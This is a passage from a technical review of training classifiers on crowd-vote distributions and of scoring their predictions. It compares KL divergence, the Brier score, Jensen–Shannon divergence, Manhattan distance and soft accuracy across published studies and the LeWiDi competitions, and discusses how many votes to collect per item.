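| CIFAR-10H, contested subset | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.55 | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on votes gave lower KL divergence than training on plurality labels on all three datasets (p < 0.0001 for each). The reductions were 32% on CIFAR-10H, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN, an average of about 20%. Singh and colleagues report the average as 32%, which is the figure for CIFAR-10H alone.

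On CIFAR-10H, training on plurality labels gives slightly higher accuracy and clearly worse KL divergence than training on votes. This counts as a rank reversal, but the accuracy gap is so small that it could easily disappear with ten more seeds.

The 3.6-point gain on ChaosNLI is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues searched for the best training settings separately for each target, and the learning rate they chose for votes was ten times the one for plurality labels. They selected settings by validation loss, which is a different quantity for each target, and not by accuracy. A search for the most accurate settings might have given a different gap. The p-values also account only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of test items.

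### Medieval scripts

The drop in accuracy may be larger on items that a single label summarizes poorly. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin, 2026) uses 715 pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts, in 14 classes that combine a regional style with a degree of cursiveness. An expert scored each manuscript's resemblance to six regional styles and to square and cursive writing, and the researchers converted these scores into a distribution over the 14 classes, which takes the place of crowd votes.

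They trained a ResNet-50 on either the single labels or the expert's distributions. They used five splits and never put pages of one manuscript in both the training and the test data. To measure the match with the expert they used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is also zero for a perfect match. The brackets give 95% intervals or p-values:

| Pages | Score | Single labels | Expert distributions | Difference |
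|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Accuracy | 54.1% | 50.9% | −3.2 points (−8.8 to +2.3) |
| All | JS divergence | 0.290 | 0.253 | −0.036 (−0.061 to −0.012) |
| 97 mixed pages | Accuracy | 44.3% | 24.7% | −19.6 points (p = 0.19) |
| 97 mixed pages | JS divergence | 0.386 | 0.275 | −0.111 (p = 0.010) |

The rows for JS divergence leave out 25 pages that have no usable distribution. A page counts as mixed if no class has 60% of the expert's weight.

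Over all pages, the network trained on distributions matches the expert significantly better. The difference in accuracy is not significant, but its confidence interval includes a loss of almost nine points. When Naryzhnyi and colleagues repeated the training, all four runs with distributions were less accurate than all three runs with single labels, by an average of 2.5 points (p ≈ 0.06). Equal accuracy is possible, but a small loss looks more likely.

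Accuracy on the mixed pages appears to drop by about 20 points. These pages come from only 16 manuscripts, and accuracy changed on only five of them. With five changes, the test's smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so it could not have confirmed even a real drop.

Part of the loss probably comes from how the expert's scores were converted into distributions. If the expert scored a manuscript about equally for square and cursive, the conversion puts most of the weight on semi-square, while the single label may be square. The class with the most weight differed from the single label on 115 of 690 pages. A network that reproduced the distributions perfectly would be marked wrong on all of these pages, so the experiment partly compares different answers, not just hard and soft versions of the same answer.

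The study also shows how unreliable a ranking from single training runs can be. Training with cross-entropy is equivalent to training with KL divergence, because the two losses differ only by a constant. Yet when the researchers scored whole manuscripts, an original run of each differed in accuracy by 4.7 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.8). That interval reflects the choice of manuscripts but not the randomness of training.

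### Better labels or softer labels

When researchers replace official labels with votes, the new target spreads its weight over several classes, and its most popular class may differ from the old label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated these two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* by adding a third target, the plurality label of the new votes.

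The researchers used 3,045 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 2,484 artificial images that a network had made by blending two digits. Another network had generated label distributions for the artificial images. About six people examined each image and answered yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits. The researchers converted each person's answers into shares, with unsure counting half as much as yes, and averaged the shares over people. The new plurality label differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones.

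The table gives results for LeNet, the most capable of three small networks, on test images where people disagreed. Accuracy is against the new plurality label, KL divergence is from the human label distribution, and all figures are averages over six seeds:

| Training target | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: KL | Blended digits: accuracy | Blended digits: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
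| New plurality labels | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human label distributions | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

On MNIST, relabelling alone did not improve accuracy, and softening the new labels added 2.9 points. On the blended digits, relabelling and softening each added 4.4 points. On the blended digits where all annotators agreed, relabelling added 14.8 points and softening added 4.0. Without the middle row, which shows the new labels before softening, a reader would have attributed the whole 18.8-point gain to soft labels.

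The improvement in KL divergence came almost entirely from disputed images. On the unanimous MNIST images, LeNet's KL divergence was 0.175 with plurality labels and 0.181 with human distributions, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

Soft labels generated by a network were a poor substitute for human ones. On disputed blended digits, the LeNet trained on the generated distributions matched the generated labels 88.0% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the LeNet trained on human distributions. Against the human plurality labels, the first scored 56.3% and the second 65.1%. The images and predictions were the same in both tests, so this is another reversal caused by the choice of reference labels, this time with accuracy as the only metric.

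Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used small networks and simple images, and warn against assuming that the results carry over to natural photographs or language.

### The circularity objection

A network trained to minimise cross-entropy against votes has an advantage over one trained to predict plurality labels when the two are compared by cross-entropy against votes. Singh and colleagues deliberately matched the training objective to the test. Naryzhnyi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their comparison isn't neutral.

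The result still has value even though the training targets match the test measure, because all these studies tested networks on new items, where a network that had merely memorised its training targets would do badly. If a user needs to predict how people will vote, training for that task is no more suspicious than training on official labels and measuring official-label accuracy. But the network may have learned the habits and mistakes of one crowd, which appear in both the training and the test votes. Or it may have learned only to be less confident, which temperature scaling could achieve with much less computation.

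Testing against labels from another source addresses the first worry. Peterson and colleagues did this when they trained networks from scratch and scored them without using the votes. The networks trained on votes scored better, even though the other networks had been trained on the same kind of label as the reference.

Wright and Augenstein also changed the dataset, training RoBERTa on one with crowd labels and testing it on another with separately made labels. They used 20 seeds for each of four tasks. They measured F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and log loss after temperature scaling, so that a method couldn't win merely by being less confident. Soft labels beat expert labels on F1 for textual entailment (800 training pairs) and medical relations (975 training sentences). Expert labels won on parts of speech. The researchers suggest this is because the experts had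 corrected the output of a program trained on Wall Street Journal articles, and the test sentences came from the same newspaper.

The fourth task, toxic comment detection, used different groups of annotators for training and testing. F1 was almost 20 points lower after training on the first group's plurality labels than after training on labels from the original annotators. Soft labels did much better than the plurality labels, although plain vote shares did clearly worse than distributions from models of the annotators. Adding soft labels improved the recalibrated log loss on every task except parts of speech. These results are the best evidence that the benefit isn't limited to imitating one crowd, but the benefit depends on choosing a suitable way to make the soft labels.

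Naryzhnyi and colleagues addressed the second worry with label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the weight from the single label and spreads it evenly over all classes. This softens the target without adding information about the item. On whole pages, label smoothing lowered expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.092, almost exactly as much as the expert's distributions did. But the network's JS divergence from the expert was 0.300, no better than the 0.290 for single labels. The network therefore learned something from the expert's distributions about which scripts resemble each other, and not just lower confidence.

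Temperature scaling would be a stricter control than label smoothing, because it can be fitted to the votes. Peterson, Uma and Singh and their colleagues all compared networks trained on votes with networks that hadn't been recalibrated. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, a single temperature fitted to CIFAR-10H votes gave two networks cross-entropies of 0.293 and 0.278. Peterson and colleagues' eight types of network reached between 0.26 and 0.35 after fine-tuning on the votes. Because the networks differ, these figures don't show that the two approaches are equally good, but they suggest that much of the gain from fine-tuning came from correcting overconfidence.

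Unlike temperature scaling, soft-label training can teach a network to tell disputed items from clear ones. The correlation between the entropy of its predictions and that of the votes is a partial test of whether it does. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training on votes instead of plurality labels raised this correlation from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the contested CIFAR-10H images. For Uma and colleagues' scenes, it rose from 0.15 to 0.39. These correlations are still far from 1, and they use votes from the same crowd that supplied the training votes.

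Pavlovic and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence with the share of people who had answered "unsure" at least once. On MNIST, LeNet's confidence had a rank correlation of −0.70 with this share after training on human distributions and −0.47 after training on plurality labels. The share is only partly independent of the training target, because an "unsure" answer also added weight to a class in that target.

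If a network is already trained, the sensible first step is to fit a temperature to some votes and measure how far the cross-entropy remains above the entropy floor. Recalibration alone may be nearly enough, as it was for Bisharat and colleagues. Retraining is most likely to be worthwhile when the recalibrated network still gives similar probabilities to items that people agree on and items they disagree on.

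## Other scores that compare predictions with votes

Several scores besides cross-entropy measure how well a classifier predicts votes. Some of the experiments above used the Brier score or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and other researchers report Manhattan distance, soft accuracy or entropy correlation. All of these use more of the predicted distribution than its top-1 class, but they can rank the same classifiers differently.

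### Five scores on small examples

The Brier score of an item is the sum of the squared differences between predicted probabilities and vote shares:

Brier score = Σ (q_k − p_k)²

Manhattan distance uses the absolute differences instead:

Manhattan distance = Σ |q_k − p_k|

Half of this is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn q into p. Soft accuracy is the overlap of the two distributions:

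soft accuracy = Σ min(p_k, q_k)

When the vote shares add up to 1, soft accuracy is 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two scores always rank classifiers in the same order. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS divergence = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Researchers usually compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms, which makes its maximum 1. It stays finite when a classifier gives zero probability to a class with votes, because m, the average of the predicted and vote distributions, is still positive for that class.

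For the deer photograph, with its 33–13–4 vote, the results are:

| Score | Best and worst values | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 and infinity | 0.001 | 0.484 |
| Brier score | 0 and 2 | 0.0004 | 0.136 |
| Manhattan distance | 0 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.581 |
| JS divergence | 0 and 1 | 0.0004 | 0.111 |
| Soft accuracy | 1 and 0 | 0.985 | 0.710 |

All of these scores favour A, but they differ in how bad they make B look. B puts 29% of its probability on the wrong classes, yet its JS divergence is only 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) prove in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* that soft accuracy is never higher than 1 minus the JS divergence. If the votes split 50–50 and a classifier predicts 20–80, its soft accuracy is 0.70, while 1 minus its JS divergence is 0.93, which looks nearly perfect.

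The abbreviation JSD is also ambiguous. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which also reports accuracy and total variation distance, uses it for the Jensen–Shannon distance. The distance is the square root of the divergence, so B would score 0.333 instead of 0.111.

Entropy correlation is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the predictions. In the 100-item example, the votes have entropy 0 on every clear item and 0.673 on every disputed one, and method B's predictions have entropy 0.199 and 0.688. Because there are only two pairs of values and both entropies are higher on disputed items, the correlation is exactly 1, even though B gets ten plurality labels wrong. It would still be 1 if B gave 0.95 to the wrong class on every clear item,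 because entropy doesn't depend on which class gets the probability. Method A has the same entropy on every item, so its correlation is undefined. Entropy correlation is therefore useful for checking whether a classifier recognises disputed items, but it isn't enough on its own to rank classifiers.

### Scoring against a few votes

If the label distribution p is known exactly, the Brier score, Manhattan distance, JS divergence and soft accuracy are all best only when q equals p. With few votes per item this is no longer true for all of them. Suppose that 60% of a population would choose one of two classes, and each item has a single vote. The prediction with the best expected score is then:

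| Score | Best probability for the more popular class |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.60 |
| JS divergence | about 0.66 |
| Manhattan distance and soft accuracy | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are strictly proper, and *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) gives them as the standard examples. The Brier score remains strictly proper when the votes are averaged into shares, the form used in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026). The expected Brier score against a single vote exceeds the score against p by 1 − Σ p_k², whatever the classifier predicts. This constant is the chance that two random voters disagree, and it corresponds to the entropy floor in cross-entropy.

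Manhattan distance against a single vote v is 2(1 − q_v). Averaging this over votes is equivalent, apart from constants, to averaging the probabilities of the observed votes, which is an improper score. Comparing predictions with the shares of several votes reduces the problem, but five votes are not enough to remove it. If the true shares are 90% and 10% and five people vote, a classifier that predicts 0.90 for the majority label has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.236. A classifier that predicts 1.00 has a lower expected distance, 0.200, because all five voters choose that label 59% of the time. Under the Brier score, predicting 0.90 is better, with an expected score of 0.036 compared with 0.056 for predicting 1.00.

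Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, worked with a dataset in which four annotators rated pairs of questions on an 11-point scale. They warn that scoring predictions by their strict distance from so few votes may unfairly penalise smoother predictions that are closer to what a larger population would say.

### Two strictly proper scores can disagree

Two more invented methods, C and D, each classify the same two items. Each item has two possible classes, and all annotators agree on the right one. Method C gives the right class a probability of 0.999 on one item and 0.001 on the other. Method D gives it 0.28 on both.

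| | Method C | Method D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 50% | 0% | C |
| Brier score | 0.998 | 1.037 | C |
| Cross-entropy | 3.45 | 1.27 | D |

On the item that C gets right, C beats D by 1.04 in Brier score and 1.27 in cross-entropy. On the other item, C loses by only 0.96 in Brier score but by 5.63 in cross-entropy. The Brier score of one item cannot exceed 2, so the penalty for C's confident mistake is less than twice the penalty for D's moderate one (1.996 against 1.037). Cross-entropy has no maximum, and its penalty for C's mistake is more than five times its penalty for D's (6.91 against 1.27).

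In the threshold representation, the difference comes from how the two scores weight thresholds. For two classes, cross-entropy gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), while the Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 4. The weights are equal at c = 0.5, but at c = 0.01 the cross-entropy weight is about 101. C's extra mistakes on the second item are at thresholds between 0.001 and 0.28, where cross-entropy has much of its weight.

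Cross-entropy and the Brier score can rank classifiers differently, and neither ranking is wrong. Cross-entropy suits users who will act on small probabilities. For other users, the Brier score has the advantage that a few near-zero probabilities cannot decide the whole comparison. When the rankings differ, it helps to check how many items cause the difference.

### Fourteen training methods and six scores

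Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of training methods under different scores. Their six datasets covered hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic tweets, moral sentiment, natural language inference (ChaosNLI), and requests for legal help. The models were RoBERTa and TwHIN-BERT, with roughly 100 million parameters each, and LLaMA 3, with 8 billion.

The 14 methods included training on plurality labels, training on soft labels, and repeated labelling, which turns each vote into a separate training example. Other methods weighted examples by how reliable the annotators seemed, trained a separate output for each annotator, or used one of the evaluation scores as the training loss.

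Of the six scores, accuracy and macro F1 use only the top class. Macro F1 averages F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The other four scores use the votes: soft accuracy, a soft version of macro F1, 1 minus the JS divergence, and entropy correlation. On datasets where an item can have several labels, micro F1 and its soft version replace accuracy and soft accuracy.

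Counting the two parts of ChaosNLI separately, there were 13 combinations of dataset and model, and so 78 combinations with a score. Repeated labelling and soft-label training each clearly beat plurality labels in 68 of them. Kurniawan and colleagues list the exceptions, and these are concentrated in the scores that use only the top class:

| Clear wins over plurality labels | Repeated labelling | Soft-label training |
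|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or micro F1, and macro F1 | 19 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| The four scores that use the votes | 49 of 52 | 50 of 52 |
| All six | 68 of 78 | 68 of 78 |

For LLaMA on the legal texts, both methods beat plurality labels on all four vote-based scores but on neither of the other two, which include F1. Whether keeping the votes appears to help therefore depends on which scores a researcher looks at.

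Training directly on a score gave little advantage on that score. In 23 of 26 comparisons, repeated labelling and soft-label training did at least as well on JS divergence or soft accuracy as the method trained on that score. One model trained on soft accuracy predicted zero for every hate-speech test item. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of hateful tweets. The score's impropriety probably also contributed, because if most tweets get no votes for hate speech, zero is the constant prediction with the lowest average Manhattan distance.

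They also simulated how closely the scores agree. They generated 500 artificial datasets of 1,000 items each, drew random label distributions and random predictions, and correlated the scores across datasets:

| Classes | Shape of both distributions | Accuracy and soft accuracy | Accuracy and JS score | Soft accuracy and JS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Uneven | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 100 | Uneven | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
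| 10 | Nearly even | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 100 | Nearly even | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

In the simulation, soft accuracy and the JS score are nearly interchangeable, while accuracy correlates only weakly with either when there are many classes or the votes are spread out. Entropy correlation never correlated above 0.17 with any other score. But the simulated predictions appear to be unrelated to the votes, so each "classifier" is guessing and the scores differ only by chance. Real classifiers range from poor to good, which should raise the correlations. The simulation shows that the scores measure different things, but not how often they would disagree about real methods.

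### What lawyers preferred

To decide which score is best, Kurniawan and colleagues compared them with expert preferences. The legal texts came from people seeking free help in Australia, and practising lawyers had marked which of 33 areas of law applied to each. The test worked as follows:

1. A lawyer read a text and marked the relevant areas of law.
2. The lawyer then saw the outputs of two training methods for that text, limited to areas with a probability above 0.1.
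3. The lawyer chose the more accurate output, or both, or neither.
4. An algorithm turned the choices into one score per method, giving more credit for beating methods that themselves won often.

Eighteen lawyers made about 1,200 such choices on 445 texts. The table gives the correlation between each metric and the lawyers' scores across the 13 methods that could handle several labels per text:

| Metric | RoBERTa | LLaMA 3 |
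|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 minus JS divergence | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both soft micro F1 and the JS score, and preferring soft micro F1 when readers need an easily interpreted score. The evidence for choosing between the metrics is weak. With 13 methods, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, so the RoBERTa results do not show a clear difference between soft micro F1 and ordinary micro F1. None of the LLaMA correlations is statistically significant. The lawyers also ranked the methods differently for the two models, placing training on soft macro F1 first of 13 with RoBERTa and last with LLaMA.

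The test also provides little evidence about cross-entropy. Kurniawan and colleagues left it out because they expected it to correlate highly with the scores they kept, and the display hid every probability below 0.1, the range where cross-entropy differs most from the other scores. The lawyers judged which output was more accurate, not which best predicted how a group of lawyers would vote.

### From cross-entropy to distances

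The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions are the largest public test of systems that predict votes. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes the second competition, in which 30 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets of abusive or offensive language. The official score was cross-entropy against the votes, but the organisers also published F1 scores for the same predictions.

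The two rankings were similar overall. Their rank correlation, calculated from the published results with the organisers' baseline included, is about 0.87 for hate speech about Brexit, 0.81 for offensive tweets (MD-Agreement), 0.80 for abuse of chatbots (ConvAbuse) and 0.74 for Arabic misogyny (ArMIS). But individual teams could move a long way:

| Dataset | Team | F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
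| ArMIS | PALI | 83.2 | 0.469 |
| ArMIS | Lon-eå | 84.8 | 0.666 |
| MD-Agreement | babysong | 79.3 | 2.665 |
| MD-Agreement | omaimah | 62.5 | 0.610 |

On ArMIS, Lon-eå tied for first place on F1 and for 14th on cross-entropy. Its cross-entropy was barely below 0.693, the score for predicting 50–50 on every tweet, so its predictions were probably far too cautious. On MD-Agreement, babysong's F1 was almost 17 points higher than omaimah's, but its cross-entropy was more than four times as high, so it must have made some very confident mistakes. Temperature scaling might have fixed both problems.

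The top teams' scores differed less, but cross-entropy and F1 ranked those teams no more consistently. Of the seven teams with the lowest cross-entropy on ArMIS, the first two had the lowest F1 scores and the seventh had the highest.

The organisers then split the items by annotator agreement. F1 and cross-entropy were moderately correlated on items with high or middling agreement, but only weakly correlated on items where annotators were most divided. The organisers take this as a sign that cross-entropy represents disagreement better. A simpler explanation is that F1 is close to chance on the most divided items, where the 14 best systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time.

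The organisers already had doubts about cross-entropy because its lowest possible value differs between datasets. It is also asymmetric, so the penalty for an error depends on the values themselves as well as the distance between them. The organisers dropped it because of a 2024 study in which Rizzi and colleagues examined its counterintuitive properties. Rizzi and colleagues found Manhattan and Euclidean distance more suitable for two-class tasks, but they also found that the scores they examined had limitations for comparisons with more than two classes.

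For the 2025 competition, Leonardelli and colleagues used Manhattan distance for irony detection and natural language inference. For sarcasm and paraphrase ratings, which are on ordered scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far probability has to move. If every annotator rates a reply 2 out of 6, a prediction of 3 has a Wasserstein distance of 1 and a prediction of 6 has a distance of 4. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases, and cross-entropy doesn't distinguish them either, which is a strong argument for using the Wasserstein distance on rating scales.

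The case for Manhattan distance is weaker when the classes are unordered. Subtracting the entropy of the votes from cross-entropy gives the KL divergence, whose minimum is always zero, which answers the first complaint about cross-entropy at least in part. KL divergence is still asymmetric: it is 0.22 if five annotators agree and the classifier gives their class 0.8, but infinite if they split 4–1 and the classifier gives the larger group's class 1.0. Manhattan distance is 0.4 in both cases. Whether these errors should count equally depends on the use, and someone who relies on the second prediction will treat a class with a fifth of the votes as impossible.

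Manhattan distance also has the flaw described above when items have few votes, and the irony dataset has about five votes per item. The team PromotionGo trained on absolute error to match the official score and tied for first place on that dataset. This was sensible for winning the competition, but it may have made the predictions more extreme than the true vote shares. The organisers call the new distances intuitive and robust. They don't publish cross-entropies for the 2025 entries, so readers can't tell from the leaderboards how many places each team moved because of the change of score.

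Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) scored the same models several ways in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion, and five annotators judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained one. Three language models trained on the votes had almost equal macro F1, between 0.667 and 0.675. They ranked in the same order on Manhattan distance, cross-entropy, calibration against the votes and correlation with vote entropy. The best model, which predicts how many of the five annotators will say yes, had a Manhattan distance 13% lower than ordinary soft-label training and a calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.114. A much simpler classifier had a lower F1, 0.624, but beat the worst of the three on most of the vote-based scores.

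Pastor and Oostdijk also point out that under Manhattan distance, as under cross-entropy, a model that predicts about 0.5 for everything scores well on contested items without having learned anything about them. They therefore add two scores that reveal such a model, entropy correlation and the difference between the average predictions for unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no" tweets.

### Large language models

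Systems built on large language models took the top two places overall in the 2025 competition. The winner, Opt-ICL, used a model trained on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement and then on each competition dataset, with each annotator's earlier answers included in the prompt. It predicted every annotator's label separately and combined these into a distribution. But twinhter, a smaller BERT-based system, beat it on natural language inference, with a Manhattan distance of 0.233 against 0.449.

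On the irony data, the BoN Appetite team's language-model system predicted the distribution of labels better than a simple baseline, but predicted individual annotators' labels worse than another. Its Manhattan distance was 0.466, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most frequent distribution. Its error rate on individual annotators' labels was 41.4%, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most frequent label.

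Ignatev and colleagues, who came second overall, gave three models ten of each annotator's earlier answers. On irony, GPT-4o had a Manhattan distance of 0.469 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.706, which is worse than the baseline. On natural language inference, where the test had only 50 items, Llama did better, at 0.36 against GPT-4o's 0.44. Llama's weak support for some of the nine languages in the irony data may explain part of this reversal.

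Changing the prompt can alter a model's probabilities without affecting its accuracy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek 7B whether tweets about Brexit were hateful, and took its probabilities for "yes" and "no". When they added an instruction to consider different perspectives, accuracy stayed at 89.3%, but JS divergence fell from 0.36 to 0.19 and cross-entropy from 0.66 to 0.35.

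In their comparison with earlier results on ConvAbuse, F1 and cross-entropy rank GPT-3.5 and a baseline that always predicts the most common class in opposite orders. GPT-3.5, asked to state its probabilities, had a better F1 than the baseline (90.2 against 74.1) but a worse cross-entropy (3.75 against 3.48). Both cross-entropies are so far above 0.693, the value for giving two classes equal probability, that many votes must have gone to classes with a predicted probability of almost zero. The cross-entropy ranking could therefore depend on how each study clipped zeros.

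Muscato and colleagues also conclude that their model beat the best 2023 entries on MD-Agreement, with a cross-entropy of 0.24 compared with 0.47. This conclusion is almost certainly wrong. About 42% of that dataset's items have unanimous votes, and the rest divide about equally between 4–1 and 3–2 votes, so the lowest possible cross-entropy is about 0.34. A score of 0.24 is below that minimum, so the two studies must have calculated cross-entropy differently.

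## Designing and reporting a comparison

Anyone who compares classifiers on crowd-labelled data has to decide how many votes to collect per item. Suppose 60% of a population would choose one class for an item and 40% would choose another. The majority vote of a five-person panel will differ from the population's majority choice 32% of the time, and that of a 51-person panel about 7% of the time.

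### Errors from small panels

On items like this, a classifier that always picks the more popular class has an expected plurality accuracy of 68% with panels of five and 93% with panels of 51. One that always picks the less popular class gets 32% and 7%. The gap more than doubles although neither classifier has changed, so plurality accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the number of votes behind each label.

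Cross-entropy is linear in the vote shares, so a small panel makes it noisier but leaves it right on average. The estimated entropy of the votes is too low, because small panels are often more lopsided than the population. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus that entropy, so it comes out too high by the same amount. The table gives averages over many panels for the 60–40 item:

| Votes per item | Wrong plurality label | Estimated entropy | KL of a prediction of 0.60 | KL of a prediction of 0.80 |
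|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 0.673 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.556 | 0.117 | 0.222 |
| 51 | 7% | 0.663 | 0.010 | 0.115 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.673 | 0 | 0.105 |

The prediction of 0.60 is exactly right, so its true KL divergence is zero, but the estimate from five votes is 0.117. This bias depends only on the votes, so it cancels when two methods are scored on the same votes. The estimated divergences of the two predictions therefore differ by 0.105 in every row.

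Entropy estimated from a few votes is too low on average, which inflates the KL divergence, and this bias does not cancel when improvements are reported as percentages. Replacing the 0.80 prediction with the exact one removes all of the KL divergence, but with five votes it appears to remove only 47%. The bias also makes KL divergences incomparable between datasets with different panel sizes. The standard Miller–Madow correction adds (c − 1)/(2n) to the estimated entropy of an item whose n votes fall in c different classes. With five votes, this raises the average estimate from 0.556 to 0.647, much closer to the true 0.673.

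When panels are small, splitting results by agreement can make overconfident predictions look better than they are. About 9% of panels of five will be unanimous on an item that divides annotators 60–40. If researchers use the same five votes for scoring, an overconfident prediction of 0.90 gets a cross-entropy of 0.361 on the unanimous panels, while the exact prediction of 0.60 gets 0.558. Over all panels, the overconfident prediction does worse, with 0.984 against 0.673. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting the items with some of the votes and scoring the predictions with the others.

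### How many votes each score needs

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, published in May 2026, Kohli measured how many votes per training item a language model needs. Kohli trained a DeBERTa model on 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the votes on each of the SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, with five training seeds and five random draws of votes for each, and tested it against all 100 votes on 467 other pairs. The last two columns give the share of the improvement from plurality labels to 100 votes that each number of votes achieved:

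| Votes per training pair | KL divergence | Correlation with vote entropy | Share of KL improvement | Share of correlation improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality label only | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |

Ten votes per pair are nearly enough for a good KL divergence, but learning which pairs people dispute takes 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the leading class, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the less likely classes. The same pattern appeared with a RoBERTa model and with a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to carry over to other tasks.

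These requirements are for training. The same study has more useful figures for testing. Entropy estimated from three votes correlates at only 0.44 with entropy estimated from 100, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with 20. A classifier whose entropy matched the 100-vote entropy perfectly would therefore show a correlation of 0.44 on a test set with three votes per item.

Kohli also checked whether the model had merely learned the habits of its annotators, by training on 80 of the 100 votes and testing against the other 20. The KL divergence was 0.171, compared with 0.212 for the better of two models trained with label smoothing. Against all 100 votes, the figures were 0.136 and 0.177, so both rose by 0.035 and the gap stayed at 0.041. Most of the rise is probably small-panel bias, which for three classes is roughly 0.01 with 100 votes and 0.05 with 20. If so, the check is also a real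 example of the bias cancelling when two models are compared. The check doesn't show that the model would predict the votes of a different population, because all 100 votes on a pair came from the same pool of workers.

### More items or more votes

Kohli kept the set of items fixed, but a researcher with money for 1,000 votes also has to choose how to spread them, for example one vote on each of 1,000 items or 50 votes on each of 20.

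For cross-entropy, the answer follows from a short calculation. Let b be the variance between items in the expected difference between two methods' scores, and w the average variance between votes on the same item. With N items and K votes on each, the variance of the average difference is

(b + w/K)/N = (Kb + w)/(NK)

The total number of votes, NK, is fixed, so the variance rises with K, and one vote per item is best. The same is true of random-annotator accuracy. For methods A and B in the 100-item example, whose true cross-entropies differ by 0.197, b is about 0.23 and w about 1.02:

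| How to spend 1,000 votes | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 vote on each of 1,000 items | 0.035 |
| 10 votes on each of 100 items | 0.057 |
| 50 votes on each of 20 items | 0.111 |

If preparing a new item costs as much as r votes, the best number of votes per item is √(rw/b), which is about seven in this example when r = 10.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a different conclusion for other scores. They simulated two machines that answer every item K times, as K human annotators do. Machine A draws its answers from the same distribution as the humans. Machine B draws them from that distribution mixed with random noise. The researchers fitted the simulated distributions to real datasets and looked for the smallest number of human votes that could distinguish A from B at p ≤ 0.05. The brackets give the votes per item that worked best at that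 budget, with 30% noise:

| Dataset | Plurality accuracy | Manhattan distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 1,000 (200) |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (300) |
| Offensive language (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 1,000 (100) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (500) |

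Accuracy usually worked best with one or two votes per item, and the other scores usually with many more. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that the right number depends on the metric, and that about 1,000 votes in total can be enough if researchers divide them well.

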